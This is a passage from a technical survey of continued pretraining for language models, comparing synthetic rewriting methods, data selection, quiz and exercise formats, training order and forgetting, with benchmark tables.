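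The model could also use the articles in ways that the questions didn't test. The researchers instruction-tuned it and asked how dentistry in the United States had changed, without naming any article. It described the growth of cosmetic dentistry, which one of the articles covers. It could also compare that article with the same author's piece on the film *Fight Club*, although no synthetic text discussed both.

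EntiGraph adds no new information, so Yang and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model to explain why it helps. The model treats a corpus as a network of entities and assumes that training on the documents teaches only the links they state directly. If one sentence links A to B and another links B to C, a rewriter that has to discuss A and C will spell out the connection, and the trained model can then learn it. Accuracy after t rewrites is

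Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k) · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

p is the share of links that the documents state directly, and C sets how many more the rewriter can work out. aₖ is the chance that one rewrite supplies a given link of type k, and μ(k) is the share of links of that type. If every link had a 1% chance, 100 rewrites would supply 63% of the missing links and 300 would supply 95%. In practice some links turn up much sooner than others, so accuracy grows quickly, then slowly, then stops growing. The formula fits the measured scores well, but a sum with so many adjustable terms would fit most smooth curves that level off.

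### Active Reading

Lin and colleagues let the model choose how to rewrite each document. In the first stage of Active Reading, the model proposes several ways to study a document, such as putting the events on a timeline, linking a new fact to something familiar, or inventing quiz questions. In the second stage, it applies each proposal to the document separately, and the results become the training text. A variant tells the model what kind of test to expect, such as a trivia contest, and asks it to imagine some of the questions first.

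The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of each kind of text, with 10% replay. They tested it on the Wikipedia questions and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench, finding facts | FinanceBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
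| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, told about the test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Lin and colleagues think variety explains Active Reading's higher scores better than coverage of the facts does. The Active Reading texts about a document shared fewer word sequences with one another than the other methods' texts did. To check coverage, the researchers had a larger model judge whether each method's text contained the answers to 100 of the Wikipedia questions. Most answers appeared in every method's text after about 75 generated passages per document, and the question-and-answer text covered the most, although it led to lower scores.

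Adding 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training set substantially lowered accuracy on the original questions. Raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in much more general text restored it. The researchers then rewrote all 6 million articles into a trillion tokens and trained an 8-billion-parameter model called WikiExpert on them, along with a trillion tokens of general text. It correctly answered 23.5% of SimpleQA, the larger set from which the Wikipedia questions come, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama and 17.1% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The same method reached 66% on a small collection. WikiExpert had only about a fifth as much synthetic text per article, so the size of the corpus may not be the only cause of the gap.

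### SEAL

A developer can also train the rewriter itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In its method, SEAL, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and lists its implications. The researchers sample five lists per passage, train a separate copy of the model on each, and ask each copy questions about the passage. They then train the rewriter to produce lists like the one whose copy answered best.

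In tests on one passage at a time, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and only 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on lists written by the original Qwen raised the score to 39.7%, lists from the much stronger GPT-4.1 raised it to 46.3%, and lists from the SEAL rewriter raised it to 47.0%. A single model trained on 200 passages, with five lists for each, scored 43.8% with SEAL's lists and 41.0% with the original Qwen's. SEAL overtook GPT-4.1 after two rounds of training, and further rounds added little.

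A round covers only 50 passages but takes about six hours on two high-end GPUs, because five lists for each passage and three repeats make 750 runs of training and testing. The method also needs questions and answers for every passage used to train the rewriter, and few organisations have those for their documents. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) changes one part of the design by having the model write its own rewriting instructions instead of following fixed ones.

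### SPA and the matched comparison

SPA (Scaling Prompt-engineered Augmentation) is much simpler than the methods it was built to challenge. Tang and colleagues wrote seven prompts and ran them repeatedly on every document, with each prompt producing an equal share of the text. The prompts call for key concepts, a mind map, a list of implications, critical-thinking questions, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation.

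They compared SPA with the other methods at equal amounts of synthetic text. The first test used the 200 short passages from SQuAD, a reading dataset, with Qwen2.5-7B as both rewriter and student. The second used the long QuALITY documents, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the rewriter and Llama 3 8B as the student. The EntiGraph score comes from Yang and colleagues, who used GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | SQuAD, 120 million tokens | QuALITY, 455 million tokens |
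|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.3 | 39.3 |
| SEAL | 74.2 | – |
| Plain rephrasing | 86.9 | – |
| Generated questions and answers | 89.6 | 52.3 |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2 |
| Active Reading | 90.3 | 51.8 |
| SPA | 91.3 | 57.0 |
| No training, but with the passage in the prompt | 91.4 | – |

The SQuAD passages total about 30,000 tokens. Their 640,000 rewrites, at roughly 190 tokens each, total 120 million, about 4,000 times as many. For QuALITY, the expansion is 350 times, from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million.

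On short passages, most of the gain came from the amount of text. Plain rephrasing, the crudest method in the table, came within 4.4 points of the best one, and SPA beat Active Reading by about ten of the 974 questions. On QuALITY, SPA's lead over EntiGraph is also small, but it held when Tang and colleagues retrained a model on the published EntiGraph text. Depending on which team's training code they used, EntiGraph scored 54.5% or 55.6% and SPA scored 56.6% or 57.0%. An elaborate pipeline is apparently unnecessary if the prompts are good and there is enough text.

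The researchers also tested questions that require combining several news articles, using 15 million synthetic tokens from 609 articles. SPA scored 86.6% with Qwen and 88.4% with Llama, ahead of EntiGraph (85.4% and 84.3%) and Active Reading (83.3% and 84.4%). Before this training, Qwen and Llama answered 60.9% and 73.2% of the questions without seeing any article, so the questions are easier than they sound.

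### Why SEAL stalled

SEAL was ahead of SPA with five rewrites per passage but had fallen behind by 27. Tang and colleagues noticed that many of SEAL's rewrites were almost the same. To measure this, they took 105 rewrites of a passage from each method, cut each rewrite to 100 words and compressed each method's set with gzip, a program that saves space by storing repeated strings only once. Averaged over five passages, SEAL's text shrank to about a nineteenth of its size, plain rephrasing's to a fifth, and SPA's and Active Reading's to a little under a quarter.

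This happens because the training method favours whichever rewrite works best on its own. Zweiger and colleagues observed that the rewriter soon settled on short, simple statements of fact. Five good lists of such statements are a sensible choice if the model is trained on only five, but the three-thousandth list in the same style teaches it almost nothing.

One of Tang and colleagues' seven prompts asks for implications, the same request that SEAL starts from. Used alone and without reinforcement learning, that prompt gave 85.5% on SQuAD with 22 million tokens, while SEAL's trained rewriter gave 74.2% with more than five times as much text.

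Variety doesn't explain every difference between the methods. On SQuAD, question-and-answer text was more repetitive than plain rephrasing but led to a higher score. On QuALITY, Active Reading produced the most varied text but scored about five points below SPA. To investigate this, Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on the output of each study strategy for five of the long documents. Many of the strategies Active Reading generated left the model less accurate than before training. Rewritten versions therefore need to contain useful information as well as differ from one another.

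### What each prompt contributes

Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on the output of each of the seven SPA prompts, with 22 million tokens every time. The model trained on lists of implications scored highest and the one trained on key concepts scored lowest (79.0%), while the other five scored between 81.9% and 84.7%. Training on the output of all seven prompts together gave 87.7%, 2 to 9 points more than any single prompt.

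They then removed prompts one at a time, starting with the weakest. As the set shrank from seven prompts to one, the score went from 87.7% to 86.1%, 87.3%, 87.7%, 85.0%, 88.2% and 85.5%. The set of two, implications and critical-thinking questions, scored highest, while the set of three scored slightly below the implications prompt alone. These uneven results suggest that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. On QuALITY, the two-prompt set did slightly worse than all seven (51.5% against 52.3%). Mixing prompts is probably a good default, but these results don't show which ones to choose.

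### Does the rewriter have to be a stronger model?

For short texts, a model can usually rewrite its own training material. Abonizio and colleagues found no significant difference between paraphrases written by GPT-4o and by the small Llama 2 model they were training. In the SEAL experiment with 200 passages, training on lists from the original Qwen gave slightly higher accuracy than training on lists from GPT-4.1. Lin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on text it wrote itself and 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest a model may learn more easily from text close to what it already understands.

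For long documents, by contrast, the choice of rewriting model matters. With 27 million tokens of generated questions and answers about QuALITY, the student scored 53.0% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text and 47.5% when gpt-oss-120b did. Increasing the gpt-oss-120b text 17-fold, to 455 million tokens, raised the student's score to only 57.0%, so using the better rewriter helped about as much as several doublings of the text. SPA also improved, from 52.3% with gpt-oss-120b to 55.5% with GPT-4o. However, gpt-oss-120b cost only about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

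### Corrupting the text instead of rewriting it

A method published in September 2026 avoids most of this cost. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, kept the original documents and damaged them slightly and differently on each pass. The simplest version replaces a random share of the input tokens with other tokens from the vocabulary. The model still has to predict the original next token:

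L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x̃₁, …, x̃ₜ₋₁)

Each x̃ⱼ is the original token xⱼ with probability 1 − p and a random token with probability p. In a sentence about Michael Chen, "Chen" might become "ensures" in the input, and the model must still predict "continues" after "Michael ensures". A second version replaces the token with a mask marker instead. Because the exact wording before a fact keeps changing, the model can't rely on it. Such reliance caused serious problems in the biography experiments.

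The researchers used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct on two IBM technical manuals, descriptions of 24 invented companies, and Wikipedia text about obscure subjects. Averaged over the four corpora, accuracy was 13.8% before training, 17.6% after ordinary continued pretraining, and 27.7% with random replacement. Two more elaborate schemes, substituting plausible words and masking keywords, averaged 23.0% and 19.6% respectively. Random replacement worked best when it corrupted 15–30% of the tokens.

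When asked who founded one of the invented companies, the ordinary model gave the right first name but the wrong surname, and said she had been a graphic designer. The model trained with masking correctly named Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher. Ordinary training began to overfit after about seven passes over the company descriptions, while loss on held-out questions stayed stable for the models trained on corrupted text.

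The next table compares how much computation each method used on the company descriptions, including any used to generate synthetic text. A petaFLOP here is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Training | PetaFLOPs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 13.6 |
| Masking | 30 | 27.6 |
| Tenfold rephrasing | 198 | 27.4 |
| Tenfold EntiGraph | 295 | 36.1 |
| Tenfold rephrasing with corruption | 297 | 43.4 |
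| Tenfold EntiGraph with corruption | 295 | 53.1 |

Masking matched tenfold rephrasing at about a seventh of the cost, but the highest scores came from masking rewritten text, so it works better as a supplement to rephrasing than as a replacement. The gains were much smaller in other models. With masking, average accuracy rose from 17.8% to 19.9% in Qwen3-14B and from 13.9% to 14.8% in Llama 2 7B. Nobody has tested whether corrupting the text still helps when the rewritten corpus is hundreds of times the size of the original.

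### Cost and errors

A company with a million tokens of manuals would have to generate 350 million tokens at the rate used for QuALITY and 4 billion at the rate used for SQuAD. It may need less, since SPA scored 55.5% on QuALITY with GPT-4o using 27 million tokens, about 21 times the size of the source, and the 455-million-token run scored only 1.5 points higher. The company would still have to generate new versions of a document whenever that document changed.

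The rewriter can also introduce errors. One SQuAD passage says that Sunnyside, a neighbourhood of Fresno, California, has Chestnut Avenue as its western boundary and Kings Canyon Avenue and Clovis Avenue as its main roads. A rewrite that Tang and colleagues print as an example turns those two main roads into the neighbourhood's eastern and southern boundaries. It also adds that the local golf course is known for its scenic views, which the passage doesn't mention, even though the model's instructions were to avoid any facts not in the text. The rewriter was a 7-billion-parameter base model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes.

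Yang and colleagues read a few of the books in their corpus, checked some of the text GPT-4 Turbo had written about them and found no errors, but they expect more errors with difficult material such as research papers. None of these studies measured how often a trained model repeats a rewriter's mistake. Random errors should matter less when thousands of other versions give the right fact. But if a rewriter misreads an ambiguous sentence the same way every time, the trained model would learn the misreading thoroughly.

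### What the tests measure

Most of the test questions come from the same passages that the rewriter worked on, so the questions it generates may resemble the test questions. Abonizio and colleagues worried about this because GPT-4o had written both their test questions and some of their training text. When they left out the prompt that produces questions and answers, accuracy fell a lot with GPT-4o as the rewriter and less with Llama 2. They consider the results without that prompt a better guide to real use. SPA also has a prompt for generating questions, but it forbids simple recall questions, and SPA's list of implications did equally well.

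SQuAD is also an easy test of knowledge. Each answer is a phrase from a short passage, so a score of 91% shows that the model can recall what the passage says, but it is little evidence that the model can use those facts to solve a problem. After Active Reading, the model answered 66.2% of the FinanceBench questions that only required finding a fact in a filing, but 26.8% of all FinanceBench questions, many of which need calculation or reasoning.

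Scores on long documents are much lower, partly because the questions are harder. Many QuALITY questions ask about an author's views or a character's motives, and an 8-billion-parameter model often gets those wrong even with the text available. When Yang and colleagues used retrieval to give the relevant passages to Llama 3 8B, without continued pretraining, it scored 60.4%, only a few points above the scores for EntiGraph and SPA. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the full article. The small model's limited reading ability therefore accounts for much of the gap between 57% and a good score, and more rewriting is unlikely to close it.

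## Which texts should be used, and in what format and order?

Rewriting can expand a corpus that is too small, but some developers have too much text. A team building a medical model can download tens of billions of tokens of papers, much of which the model has already learned or will never need. Training on a small, well-chosen part of that text can teach the model more than training on a random sample several times larger. Adding questions and answers to the text also raises scores, though on standard benchmarks much of that gain comes from practice at following instructions. The best evidence on order supports training on questions before the new documents.

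### Choosing documents by relevance

Importance resampling needs a large mixed pool of documents and a small set of target texts that resemble the tasks the model will be used for. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) pick documents from the pool so that the selection's word frequencies match those of the target texts.

The method first lists the single words and adjacent word pairs in each document. It assigns each one to one of 10,000 buckets by hashing, a fixed rule that turns any string into a number. It then counts how often each bucket occurs in the target texts and in the pool, and gives every document in the pool a weight:

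w = Πⱼ (pⱼ / qⱼ)^zⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of bucket j in the target texts, qⱼ is its share in the pool, and zⱼ is the number of times it occurs in the document. Suppose "heparin" is 20 times as common in the target texts as in the pool, and "football" is a tenth as common. A document that contains "heparin" twice and "football" once gets a weight of 20² × 0.1 = 40, if its other words are equally common in both. The method then draws documents at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The random draw keeps more variety than taking the documents with the highest weights.

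The researchers tested importance resampling on the encoder RoBERTa and the eight classification tasks that Gururangan and colleagues had used. For each task, they drew 25 million excerpts of 256 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of 1.6 billion examples. The average F1 was 82.2 before continued pretraining, 82.6 after training on random excerpts, 83.5 after training on the hand-picked domain corpora and 83.8 with importance resampling. The 0.3-point difference between the last two is too small to mean much, since scores on one task varied by several points between runs. But the method doesn't require an expert to pick sources, and it selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one machine without GPUs.

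Language models can be used to select relevant texts based on more than word counts. In *LAMDAS*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a short prefix (learned vectors placed before the input) to make a model better at predicting a small set of reference texts. They kept a candidate document if the model assigned it a higher probability with the prefix than without it. Qwen2.5-7B trained on 15 billion tokens of code chosen this way averaged 35.8 on six coding benchmarks, compared with 34.5 and 33.6 for the same amount of code chosen by two earlier methods. Training on the selected code also gave better results than training on the whole pool.

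Even relevant text is of little use if the model already knows it. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 418 million tokens of Wikipedia. The model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.3% on trivia questions and from 26.0% to 25.3% on questions that require combining two articles.

### Choosing what the model can learn

Even in a relevant document, the model learns little from many of the tokens. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on individual tokens. The loss fell on only 26% of them, while it stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

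They therefore trained each model only on the tokens that seemed learnable. They first trained a copy of the model, called the reference model, on 0.5 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. Then they scored each token x in the larger corpus by its excess loss:

excess(x) = −log p_model(x) + log p_ref(x)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.6, the excess loss is 2.30 − 0.51 = 1.79. If both give it 0.1, as they might for a digit in a random serial number, the excess is zero. TinyLlama's loss included only the 60% of tokens with the highest excess in each batch, and the larger Mistral-7B's included the top 70%. The other tokens still served as context.

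Mistral-7B scored 66.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 42.9% after ordinary training on the same pages. But the reference data included math text written by GPT models, so some of the gain may come from learning how worked solutions look. When both versions were then trained on 69,000 worked solutions and could run code, the gap on GSM8K shrank from 24 points to 3.8.

Excess loss is also a poor way to identify new facts. If a manual gives a pressure setting that appears nowhere else, neither model can predict it, so its excess loss is near zero and training skips it.

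Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, chose documents by how training on them would change the model's parameters. They used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter, to find the parameters that matter most for general text. For each medical document, they calculated how far training would move those parameters and, separately, the others. They then chose documents whose effects were large and differed from one another.

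The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on 10 billion medical tokens. The medical score averages three question sets, and the general score averages five tests of other abilities.

| Documents chosen | Change in medical score | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Lowest perplexity | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Highest perplexity | +1.5 | −3.5 |
| By effect on parameters | +4.4 | −0.1 |

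The model learned more from high-perplexity text than from low-perplexity text, but training on the high-perplexity text also did more damage. A single perplexity threshold therefore can't both maximize learning and minimize damage.

Variety within the set mattered as well. TinyLlama's medical gain was 3.0 points when documents were chosen by their individual scores and 5.5 when they were chosen as a set, because the top-scoring documents tended to repeat one another. The gain was 3.0 points with 1 billion selected tokens, 4.5 with 2 billion and 5.5 with 4 billion, so the gain per added token shrank as the selection got larger.

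*OPUS* (2026) describes a method that selects data afresh at every training step. Qwen3-8B did better on science benchmarks after training on 0.5 billion tokens selected this way than after training on 3 billion random ones.

These savings matter for a field with billions of tokens of text. But a company training a model on the facts in its few thousand documents has little reason to leave any out, since a document that doesn't improve a benchmark score may be the only source for a fact.

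### Filtering, deduplication and background texts

Quality filters may help less as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained from scratch on either about 670 million tokens of web text or one of five filtered versions of it. The filtered versions worked better for small models, but the largest model, with a billion parameters, had the lowest loss when trained on the unfiltered text. This is only indirect evidence about continued pretraining, but it suggests caution about discarding untidy text when the corpus is small.

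Developers usually remove identical documents before looking for near-duplicates, because the first step takes little compute and leaves less work for the second. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an Indian-language model whose developers followed this order. They then sorted documents into three quality tiers using signals such as repetition, invalid characters and perplexity. They gave synthetic translations and rewrites less weight, and left them out of the highest-quality text that they saved for the end of training.

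Removing too many duplicates can also lower quality, probably because the number of copies reflects a document's importance, according to the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025). In a domain corpus, a program may also remove one of two editions of a manual as a near-duplicate, even though they state the same facts in slightly different words, the kind of variation that helped in the biography experiments. It seems safer to delete exact copies and outdated editions, and to keep other documents that merely overlap.

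A developer can also add texts that explain what the documents take for granted. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that models did better when the training data included either related context or prerequisite knowledge. Context mainly improved recall of facts, and prerequisites mainly improved inference. However, neither consistently worked better than paraphrases with the same number of tokens, so background texts aren't an obvious replacement for paraphrasing.

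### Raw text or exercises?

Continued pretraining on raw text can teach a model about a field while making it worse at answering questions. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) found this in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, where they trained LLaMA-7B on biomedical abstracts, financial news and court opinions. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, the model beat the original in all three fields, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. With prompting alone, it scored 2.5 points lower than the original in biomedicine and 1.0 lower in finance, but 0.8 higher in law.

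AdaptLLM adds exercises after each document. A program finds them in the text using simple rules, without a language model. A document's title becomes the answer to a request for a summary, and two sentences joined by "therefore" become a question about whether the first implies the second. The average document gets about two exercises. AdaptLLM also mixes in general instructions (requests and responses on all kinds of subjects), and its paper tests each ingredient separately.

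| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Text with exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

Training on general instructions alone, with no domain corpus, gave about three-quarters of the full mixture's gain in finance and more than four-fifths in law, so most of the improvement in those two fields came from better instruction following. In biomedicine, instructions alone lowered the score, while the full mixture raised it by 3.1 points.

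AdaptLLM's rules can only produce a few kinds of exercise. *Improving Domain Adaptation through Extended-Text Reading Comprehension* (2024) replaces these exercises with questions written by ChatGPT, and then by a cheaper 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. In *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024), Cheng, Gu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples from a wide range of existing datasets to write instructions and responses about any text. It wrote about five pairs per document. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the documents with these pairs added, again mixed with general instructions.

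Training on domain text with written exercises raised the average biomedical score from 53.6 to 61.3, and the finance score from 70.1 to 74.7, about level with the much larger Llama 3 70B. But general instructions without any domain text gave 58.6 and 73.3, and adding raw domain text to them gave 58.4 and 72.0, so only the text with exercises improved on instructions alone.

The individual tests also suggest that the model gained more in skill than in knowledge. Most of the biomedical tests supply the text that the model has to classify or answer questions about. The exception is a set of US medical licensing questions, which the model has to answer from its own knowledge. Its score on them fell from 40.6 to 38.0. In finance, the whole average gain came from a test of calculations based on company reports, where the score rose from 49.9 to 74.6. Some of the training material was also wrong.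 GPT-4 judged 86% of the biomedical responses accurate, but only 70% of the financial ones.

### Quizzes and dialogue tasks

In *TELLME*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) borrowed an idea from educational psychology, that people remember material better if they answer open questions about it. They took 100,000 biomedical abstracts and 100,000 financial news articles and had GPT-4o-mini write three question-answer pairs for each. The questions had to go beyond the text, so an article about a French law on high-frequency trading might lead to a question about how such trading affects market volatility. Each training example contained a text followed by its questions and answers, and the loss included the text and the answers but not the questions.

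The experiments used three Llama 3 models and SmolLM2, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on three finance and three medical benchmarks. The average score across all four models and both fields was 34.8 before training, 34.7 after ordinary continued pretraining, 34.3 with Instruction Pre-Training's format and 36.5 with quizzes. The paper's headline improvement of 23.6% is for one model. It compares quizzes with ordinary training followed by instruction tuning, which had left that model worse at finance than before.

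Little of this gain appears to come from new knowledge. In medicine, training with the quizzes raised scores by an average of 0.09 points over the untrained models. In finance, the average gain was 3.2 points, but each model gained between 0.1 and 0.8 points on the benchmark closest to a knowledge exam. Most of the rest came from labelling central bank statements and predicting market movements from headlines. Before training, all three Llama models scored 22.04 on the central bank test, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question. Learning to use the other labels would raise the score without any new knowledge of finance.

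The quizzes may also help models retain what they learn. When SmolLM2 trained on finance and then on medicine, its finance score fell by 0.94% if the finance training had included quizzes and by 5.72% if it hadn't.

*IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) addresses instruction-tuned models whose base version isn't available. It turns each sentence of the documents into a request and a response, so that training keeps the format of a conversation. The model fills in a missing token in one task and a missing phrase in another. In a third, it lists the subject, verb and object of each statement, or writes the sentence from such a list.

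The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on news articles and scientific papers, then tested them on questions about those documents. The dialogue tasks beat ordinary continued pretraining in 19 of 24 comparisons. In one case, ordinary training of all Llama's parameters on the news articles cut its score for word overlap with the right answer from 34.7 to 0.2, while the relation task raised it to 36.8. With LoRA, ordinary training reached 37.2, and only the missing-phrase task did better, at 38.6. The researchers ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

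Training on questions and answers can still teach facts if the questions are about the documents' content. In the Active Reading experiments, generated questions and answers taught the model many more obscure facts from Wikipedia than repeating the original articles did. *Autolearn* (2026) found that training on questions and answers taught a model more new facts, while training on raw text preserved more of its existing knowledge. For example, the model answered a question about keratin correctly 90% of the time after training on raw text and 78% of the time after training on questions and answers.

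### Questions before documents

A model usually trains on new documents and then learns to answer questions. Jiang and colleagues reversed this order in a method they call pre-instruction-tuning. They reasoned that questions and answers are simple, whereas documents pack many facts into complicated sentences. A model that first learns what people ask may then store the facts in a form it can retrieve when questioned. The idea came from the biography experiments, in which mixing questions with documents helped.

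The best training order has three stages. Llama-2 first trains on questions and answers about 1,720 Wikipedia articles on films, then on those questions and answers mixed with the articles, and finally on 256 new film articles, which the test covers. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 48.1% of the test questions correctly with this order, 45.4% without the first stage, and 30.3% with the usual order. The 70-billion-parameter model improved from 46.4% with the usual order to 62.7% with the new order without the first stage.

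Several variations help to explain the gain:

- When the smaller model saw only questions before the new articles, it scored 28.6%, barely better than the 27.6% it reached with no questions at all.
- When it trained on the questions and then separately on their articles, it scored 32.5%. By the end of that second step, its accuracy on the training questions had dropped from almost perfect to 30%, so mixing the two was important.
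- Within the mixed stage, placing questions before their article gave 45.9% and placing them after it gave 43.2%.
- Giving extra weight to the words in the articles that answer a question didn't help, so the method does more than draw attention to important words.

Familiarity with film questions does not explain all of the gain, since the smaller model still scored 36.9% when the early stages used articles on other subjects, compared with 23.6% for the usual order. On invented biographies, the method raised accuracy from 29.6% to 58.1%, though the original model scored 95.2% with the biography in its prompt. On 93 questions that people had asked Google, the method raised accuracy from 21.5% to 29.0%.

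Later tests support the idea less strongly. When Kim, Won and colleagues applied pre-instruction-tuning to their four newer models, the average finance score was 34.7, compared with 32.7 for ordinary training and 35.5 for quizzes placed after each article. Putting the quiz before its article in the same training example gave 32.7, the same as ordinary training. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the finance benchmarks don't test whether the model recalls the training articles. *Inject, Align, Recover* cautions that published scores for this family of methods aren't comparable, since the studies differ in corpus, model, training order and tests.

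### The evidence for each choice

The table lists the main choices and the scale of the tests behind the evidence for each.

| Choice | Evidence | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the word frequencies of target texts | Average F1 of 83.8, against 82.6 for random text and 83.5 for hand-picked text | RoBERTa, 6.4 billion tokens per task |
| Train only on learnable tokens | 24 points on GSM8K, but 3.8 after both models trained on worked solutions | 7 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens |
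| Choose documents by their effect on parameters | Medical gain of 4.4 points, against 0.5 for random documents | 8 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens, LoRA only |
| Skip quality filtering | Lower loss for the largest model, in original pretraining only | 1 billion parameters, 670 million tokens |
| Add exercises by rule, with general instructions | 3.1 to 4.8 points, mostly from the instructions in finance and law | 7 billion parameters, three fields; a 13-billion-parameter model gained 5.6 points in biomedicine |
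| Add written instructions and responses, with general instructions | 4.6 and 7.7 points, about two-thirds of it from the general instructions | 8 billion parameters, two fields |
| Add a quiz after each article | 1.6 points on average, almost none in medicine | 1 to 8 billion parameters, 100,000 articles per field; also tried at 70 billion with LoRA |
| Turn sentences into dialogue tasks | Better than ordinary training in 19 of 24 comparisons, single runs | 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, up to 3,000 documents |
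| Show questions before new documents | 16 to 18 points on closed-book questions | 7 and 70 billion parameters, 256 new articles |

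## How much does the model forget, and what prevents it?

After continued pretraining, a model's scores outside the domain can fall by anything from a point or two to a large fraction. Instruction-tuned models are especially vulnerable because the skills they learned last are the easiest to damage. Mixing general text into the training data reduces forgetting. Limiting how much the parameters change also reduces it, but the model then often learns less about the domain. In the largest test so far, the best balance between learning and forgetting came from training heavily on the domain text and then averaging the new parameters with the old ones.

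### Why domain training damages other abilities

A model uses the same parameters for everything it does, so an update that makes a court opinion easier to predict also slightly changes how the model writes code or recalls history. This does little harm in the original pretraining, because code and history soon turn up again and further updates repair the damage. When a model trains only on court opinions, it can get worse at code and history without any effect on the training loss.

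The damage is often modest. In the software-engineering study, for example, continued pretraining lowered general language scores by an average of 1.1 points. But an average can hide forgetting, since a newly learned fact makes up for a lost one. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question. They counted the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, then subtracted the share that luck would produce:

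chance forgetting = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

Here a is the accuracy before training, b is the accuracy afterwards and k is the number of answer options. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. The model got 20% of the questions wrong before training, so it probably guessed another 6.7% correctly. If it now misses 30% of those guessed questions, luck accounts for 2 percentage points of the apparent forgetting.

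The researchers applied this measure to Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba built by continuing the pretraining of its general Qwen2.5 models. Across 12 benchmarks, forgetting was low to moderate. Larger models forgot slightly less, and the mathematics models forgot more than the coding models. Some of the measured forgetting came from a change in how the models responded rather than lost knowledge. For example, when asked who was president of the United States, a coding model might answer and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to score. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced this problem.

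### Why instruction-tuned models lose more

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models for one pass over 5,000 invented news articles about changes in the world. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the articles, with outdated facts among the wrong options, and with seven tests of other abilities. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, along with the scores of the base model Alibaba made it from.

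| Test | Base model | Instruction-tuned | After training on the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Coding | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Mixed reasoning problems | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning about short stories | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| Broad academic knowledge | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
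| Questions about the articles | – | 15.5 | 40.9 |

The largest losses came in the three abilities that instruction tuning had improved most. Across the seven tests, the correlation between a model's gain from instruction tuning and its later loss was 0.83 for this model, 0.94 and 0.98 for two others, and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The model seems to drift back towards its base version, which makes sense because documents look like pretraining text and don't call for a helpful reply. Seven tests are few, but one of the exceptions also supports this explanation. Instruction tuning had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the mixed reasoning problems from 56.5 to 47.4, and training on the articles raised it to 53.9.

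Training on documents with less new information caused less forgetting. Much of the material in a set of 3,226 biomedical documents was not new to the models, and training on this set lowered Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score by 5.5 points, compared with 14.9 points for documents with more new information. The model's mathematics score still fell by 14.8 points.

### The early drop in performance

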